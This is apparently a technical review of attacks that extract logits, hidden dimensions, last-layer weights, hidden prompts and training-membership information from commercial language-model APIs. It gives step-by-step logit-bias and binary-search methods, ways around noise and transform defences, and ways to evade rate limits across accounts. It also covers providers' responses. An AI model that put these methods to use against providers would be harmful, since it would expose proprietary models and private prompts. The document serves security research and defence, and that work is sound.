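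An order-preserving transform of a language model's outputs does not reduce what leaks through its text, unless the transform changes how the API samples that text. Known attacks give only a lower bound on this leakage. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered no prompts exactly from text, but a later text-only method recovered 21.1 per cent of the same kind of prompt.

Label-only attacks may be practical even though they need many more queries than score attacks. A score attack may need one query per record, while the boundary attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 on CIFAR-10 to do as well. They estimated that this would cost about $0.25 per record. With fewer than 100 queries, their attacks still did four percentage points better than a simple attack that checks only whether the model's label is correct.

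Li and Zhang found that on their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, 131 queries gave an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A limit on queries would therefore slow an attacker who wants to test thousands of records, but wouldn't protect one person whose record the attacker already has.

Average accuracy can be misleading, because an attacker often wants to identify a few training records with near certainty. *OSLO* (2024) reports that existing label-only attacks do poorly at finding many members while keeping false alarms rare. Hiding the scores might therefore help against such an attacker, although the paper proposes a one-shot label-only attack meant to overcome this limitation.

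The classifiers in these experiments were also small and heavily overfitted. Some were trained on as few as 1,000 records, and every attack became weaker as the training set grew. Large language models train on far more text, often seeing each passage only a few times. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that older label-only attacks worked poorly on their pre-training data but well on data used for later fine-tuning.

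The paper proposes PETAL, an attack that measures how close in meaning the model's tokens are to the real ones in a passage. It uses this to estimate how well the model predicts the passage, which an attack with access to logits would measure directly. On five open models, PETAL did about as well as advanced attacks that use logits, so hiding the logits would give little protection against it. The comparison doesn't show that either kind of attack is accurate enough to be a serious threat.

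How much a transform could protect therefore depends heavily on what information is hidden. In the table of membership attacks, removing the scores would lower the attacker's performance by less than four percentage points. For hidden prompts, it would lower performance by about 30 points on general instructions and 44 on coding prompts, but a transform would achieve this only if it made the scores useless to an inverter.

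A provider has to change the training to reduce what the label reveals about training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only two methods consistently worked: a strong penalty on large weights, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Both made the model noticeably less accurate. Accuracy fell much less when they started from a model already trained on other data and used differential privacy only for the private records.

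## Attacks on commercial APIs and the providers' responses

Most of the experiments so far used models whose details the researchers could look up. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues also attacked five models that the company was selling on 1 January 2024. They rebuilt the models' logits through the API and ran the singular-value attack on them. OpenAI checked the results and confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct.

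| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries to find it | Cost | Typical error in W | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
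| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the last layers of ada and babbage cost $16 in total. Recovering a layer's weight matrix W costs more than finding the hidden dimension h because the attacker needs the score of every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues withheld the hidden dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request and deleted their data afterwards.

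They recovered ada's and babbage's last layers only up to the unknown matrix G. They suggest an attacker might find G if the provider stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, because only the right G would give a matrix containing only permitted values. Finding G this way is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues attacked another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs add false directions. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would raise the apparent dimension from 4,096 to 4,600.

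That guess is uncertain because a model's width need not be a power of two. Babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions, a multiple of 512, and 4,608 is also a multiple of 512 and lies inside the observed range. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token, like most known models with a width of 4,096. The total could be much larger if the model used only some of its weights for each token.

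### Rebuilding the scores from five logprobs

OpenAI's API showed only the top five logprobs, but it let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the two features together:

1. The attacker sends a prompt with no bias and notes the most likely token, R.
2. They send the prompt again with a large bias B on four other tokens. The top five are now those four tokens and R.
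3. For each biased token i, they subtract R's logprob and the bias from i's logprob. Both logprobs contain the same softmax constant, so it cancels and leaves the difference between the original logits: z_i − z_R = ℓ_i − ℓ_R − B.
4. They repeat this with the next four tokens until they have covered the vocabulary.

In the toy model, the logits on prompt 1 are 3, 1, 4 and 2, so R is token C. Suppose the API shows two logprobs and the attacker adds 10 to token B's logit. The API then reports about −0.001 for B and −7.001 for C. Subtracting the bias of 10 from the difference of 7 gives −3, which equals B's original logit minus C's (1 − 4).

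With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries per prompt. OpenAI charged by the token, and gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every query, so an attacker paid for nine tokens to learn four logits. Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost by biasing one token so strongly that the model repeated it. They gave four other tokens a slightly smaller bias, which put them in the top five at every position. Each repetition counts as a new prompt, so ten repetitions yield 40 logits for 18 tokens.

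Another difficulty for Finlayson and colleagues was that OpenAI's API sometimes gave different answers to the same query. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, each with slightly different outputs. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased. The gap between those tokens' logprobs doesn't depend on the bias given to other tokens, so it identifies the copy that answered. The attacker can then build a complete vector from one copy's answers.

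This leaves room for only three biased tokens per query, and some answers come from the wrong copy. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that four copies would require 133,000 calls per vector instead of 25,000. Collecting the 4,096 vectors that determine the output subspace would then cost about $2,724 instead of $512.

Tighter limits on the API don't necessarily stop the attack. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that shows only the top token's logprob and allows only a bias of −1. Lowering another token's logit makes the top token more likely, and the attacker can calculate the other token's probability from the size of the increase. In the toy model, a bias of −1 on token A raises C's logprob from −0.440 to −0.278, so A's probability before the bias was 0.24. The change is tiny for very unlikely tokens, so this method is much less precise.

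### Searching without logprobs

An attacker who sees no scores can still use logit bias if the API always returns the most likely token, as it does at a temperature of zero. The attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes the API return token i instead of the token it would otherwise return. That bias equals the difference between the two tokens' logits.

An attacker can use binary search to find the bias at which the top token changes. The attacker tries a bias in the middle of the possible range, sees which token ranks first, and discards half the range. Narrowing a range of 100 down to 0.01 takes 14 queries. Morris and colleagues also described this search in their work on hidden prompts.

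Searching for one token's logit at a time uses more queries than necessary, so Carlini and colleagues bias up to 300 tokens at once. If the API returns token k, its biased logit is at least as high as every other token's, so a single query gives hundreds of inequalities. They combine these to calculate the lowest and highest value each logit could have, then choose the next set of biases.

At first they chose biases that would make the midpoints of all the ranges equal. Tokens with wide ranges then won too often, and the attacker learned little about the rest. Biases that gave the tokens more equal chances of winning worked better, and the last row of the table gives their results.

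| What the API shows | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Compare four tokens with R | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | Solve for five tokens at once | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Top token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Top token only | Many tokens, level midpoints | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Top token only | Many tokens, more equal chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

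The best search uses close to the fewest queries that any method could use. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits, so 18 bits of precision would take at least about 3.0 queries per logit if the logits were spread evenly over the range.

To find h for a model with 4,096 dimensions, an attacker needs the logits of about 4,100 tokens on each of 4,100 prompts, or 16.8 million logits. The five-logprob method takes about 4.2 million queries to get them. The best search takes about 62 million, so it is possible but needs about 15 times as many queries. Carlini and colleagues used the five-logprob method for all five OpenAI models and don't report running the search on a commercial model.

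Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the basic search would take 800,000 calls for each full vector, at a precision of one millionth. They counted eight steps per token, but halving a range of 100 down to one millionth takes 27 steps, so the estimate should be about 2.7 million calls.

Variation between copies of a model also limits the search, because without logprobs the attacker cannot tell which copy answered. A fixed temperature of 1 limits it too, because the API then chooses tokens at random. The attacker would have to find the bias at which two tokens appear equally often, and 10,000 samples at that bias would still leave a typical error of about 0.02 in the estimated logit gap.

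### Why an order-preserving transform doesn't stop the search

The search uses only the identity of the top token. If the API adds the customer's bias to the logits before applying an increasing function, the token with the highest biased logit remains the top token, so the function doesn't change any answer the attacker sees.

Suppose token X has a logit of 5.3 and token Y a logit of 2.6, so the gap is 2.7. The provider adds the bias to the logits and then cubes them. The attacker knows neither the logits nor the function, and starts by assuming the gap is between 0 and 8.

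| Bias on Y | Biased logits of X and Y | After cubing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3 and 6.6 | 148.9 and 287.5 | Y |
| 2 | 5.3 and 4.6 | 148.9 and 97.3 | X |
| 3 | 5.3 and 5.6 | 148.9 and 175.6 | Y |
| 2.5 | 5.3 and 5.1 | 148.9 and 132.7 | X |
| 2.75 | 5.3 and 5.35 | 148.9 and 153.1 | Y |

After five queries, the attacker knows that the gap is between 2.5 and 2.75. Twenty more would narrow that range to less than a millionth. This recovers the difference between the original logits, not the cubed ones, so the attacker can run the singular-value attack as if the transform didn't exist.

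Keeping the function secret or changing it for every query doesn't help, because the attacker only compares tokens within a single query. A very flat function could cause ties if the computer stores two different results as the same number. The attacker can usually avoid this by adding the same extra bias to both tokens, which moves them to a steeper part of the function.

The result is the same if the provider transforms only the reported scores and chooses tokens from the original logits. It also holds at a temperature of 1, since two tokens are equally likely exactly when their biased logits are equal.

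The provider can prevent this by applying the function before adding the bias. In the example, the cubed logits are 148.9 and 17.6, so the search would find a gap of 131.3. The attacker would then know the transformed scores, up to one unknown constant per prompt, and would still have to work out the function. But customers could no longer predict the effect of a bias. A bias of 100, the largest OpenAI allows, wouldn't make Y overtake X.

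The order of these steps also matters for softplus-then-perturb, the defence that withstood every attack Boyle and colleagues tried. If the API adds the bias before softplus, an attacker can add a large bias to both tokens to move them to the nearly straight part of the curve. The search then returns the true gap plus an error, which is the difference in the two tokens' noise divided by the random factor α.

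If α is spread evenly between 1 and 4, normal noise on a quarter of the tokens is about as strong as noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on every logit. Noise that strong still left a visible bend in the singular values at h in the earlier tests on Mistral-7B. This calculation suggests that logit bias could seriously weaken the defence, but nobody appears to have tried this attack.

### Restricting the API

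After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the top logprobs. Google also changed its API to make the attack harder. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with echo, an option that returned scores for the prompt's tokens.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when the attacker can use logit bias and logprobs together. Separating them therefore makes the attack more expensive, but the search is still possible. The change has a fairly small effect on customers, since it affects only those who want to see how a bias changes the probabilities.

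Even with this separation, an attacker can force any token with a large bias and read its original logprob, at one query per token, if the API reports the unbiased logprob of whichever token it generates. To prevent this, the provider has to hide the logprobs of generated tokens that wouldn't have reached the top of the list without the bias. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer claims that OpenAI masks the logprobs of generated tokens ranked below the top 20.

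Removing logit bias altogether is more effective, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But developers use logit bias to block unwanted words, force answers into a fixed format, and imitate fine-tuning by steering one model with another's scores.

A block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not promote them, would preserve the first of these uses. Carlini and colleagues say it would stop their attack, but this is true only if the API computes logprobs before applying the bans. Otherwise, banning token A in the toy model raises C's logprob from −0.440 to −0.170, which again reveals that A's probability is 0.24. Even without logprobs, an attacker could learn the order of the tokens by repeatedly banning the top one and seeing which replaces it, and the order may be enough to find h. Limiting the number of tokens a customer can ban would limit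 how much of the order an attacker could recover this way.

Providers could also use rate limits. An attacker needs at least h logits from each prompt, so if each biased query reveals five logits, a provider could allow only about h/5 of these queries per prompt. But a limit based on the true h would reveal h, so the provider has to choose the limit independently of h. The provider also has to store every customer's queries and combine records across accounts, because one attacker can open many accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that this creates privacy risks. Looking for suspicious query patterns raises similar problems, and attackers have often evaded such detectors.

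Google has limited how many requests can include logprobs. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports reaching a daily limit after three calls. A limit this low would stop a single account from running an attack that needs millions of queries, but it would also make the feature useless to most developers.

The provider could instead change the model. Carlini and colleagues describe a design that would remove the low-rank pattern itself by putting a nonlinear step between two final layers. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second layer would need more than 10 billion weights, more than many entire language models have.

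Finlayson and colleagues suggest designs without the low-rank limit, such as models that read and write individual bytes. There are only 256 byte values, so the hidden state can be longer than the list of scores. The provider would have to train a new model, but this could also fix some of the problems that large vocabularies cause. Added noise and the disguised width that Carlini and colleagues tried on GPT-2 are easier to adopt but have the weaknesses already described.

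An expensive search gives providers less protection once an attacker knows the output subspace, because about h logits are then enough to calculate the rest of any new vector. For a model with h = 4,096 and five logprobs per query, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800 calls instead of at least 20,000. One person could pay to find the subspace and publish it, and everyone else could then collect full outputs cheaply, for example to reconstruct hidden prompts.

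### The case for allowing the leak

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers shouldn't necessarily close these routes, because customers can use them to check what they are buying. A provider can change a model unannounced, and a customer who sees different answers usually can't tell why. The output subspace gives some evidence of whether the model has changed, because it depends on the last layer and not on the prompt.

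| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| Different logits, same subspace | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Subspace changed by a low-rank update | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning |
| Different subspace | Full fine-tuning |

They tested the idea on saved checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a small open model. An output from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. They had no efficient method for recognising a LoRA update, so the third row of the table remains a proposal.

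The same check could expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if a hidden prompt tells the model to give a false name. A match would be strong evidence, but a mismatch would prove little because slight fine-tuning changes the subspace.

Finlayson and colleagues consider the harm small compared with these benefits. They argue that knowing h doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that attackers could already copy models and reconstruct prompts, though full outputs make both cheaper. Carlini and colleagues agree that learning the last layer has no obvious immediate consequences, but they are more concerned that later attacks could build on it.

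An order-preserving transform would affect auditors and attackers in much the same way. If it is public and invertible, both can undo it. If it is secret, curved and different for every prompt, the outputs no longer share a subspace that an auditor could check. The ellipsoid signature has a similar limitation, because a third party who has the ellipsoid would still need unaltered outputs or a way to undo the transform.

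### What the APIs offer in late 2026

Recent papers give different accounts of how much remains exposed. Boyle and colleagues (2026) say that major models no longer support the queries used in the original attack, although a binary search may still recover the logits. In their 2025 paper on ellipsoid signatures, Finlayson and colleagues say that OpenAI's API still lets customers find the logprob of any token through logit bias. Both statements can be true if OpenAI blocked the original queries but still allows the binary search.

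OpenAI's documentation is consistent with this reading but doesn't confirm it. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main APIs, still lists a logit bias between −100 and 100 and up to 20 top logprobs per token. The page says that the bias is "added to the logits generated by the model prior to sampling", but doesn't say whether the bias affects the reported logprobs. It also warns that support differs between models, especially those that reason before answering.

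For newer models, customers report much less access than the list of options suggests. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one customer reports that requesting top logprobs causes an error on the GPT-5.4 series, and that the API returns a logprob only for the generated token. These are individual customers' reports, and OpenAI may since have changed the behaviour.

Another customer tested which options gpt-5-chat-latest accepted and posted the results in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. The model did not accept logprobs, but it accepted logit bias and a chosen temperature, which are the options the search without logprobs requires. A customer in the same thread found that the API allowed only a temperature of 1 for gpt-5-nano, which would make a search much slower.

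OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-5-chat-latest in July 2026. It set shutdown dates of 28 September for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of the models Carlini and colleagues attacked, and 23 October for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version Finlayson and colleagues used. Researchers who want to repeat the attacks will therefore need other models.

Google expanded access to logprobs and then appears to have withdrawn it from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, July 2025) announced that Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, would report logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives, and presented them as a way to build more reliable applications.

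In 2026, developers began to report problems getting logprobs from Google's APIs. One wrote in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly failed, with a message that the model didn't support logprobs. A customer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that logprobs were missing on both models in the title but still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another developer noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API had no logprob settings.

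No provider appears to have disclosed using an order-preserving transform to protect a model. The customer who described OpenAI's masking also guessed that the company calculates its reported logprobs with a separate softmax, but the stated purpose was to hide special tokens and unlikely ones. Google published the cap in Gemma 2 as part of the model's design, not as a defence.

Outsiders could detect some secret transforms. If a provider altered only the reported scores, a customer could estimate the true probabilities of common tokens by sampling and compare them with the reported ones. This test would not detect a transform applied before sampling, because the text and the scores would come from the same altered distribution.
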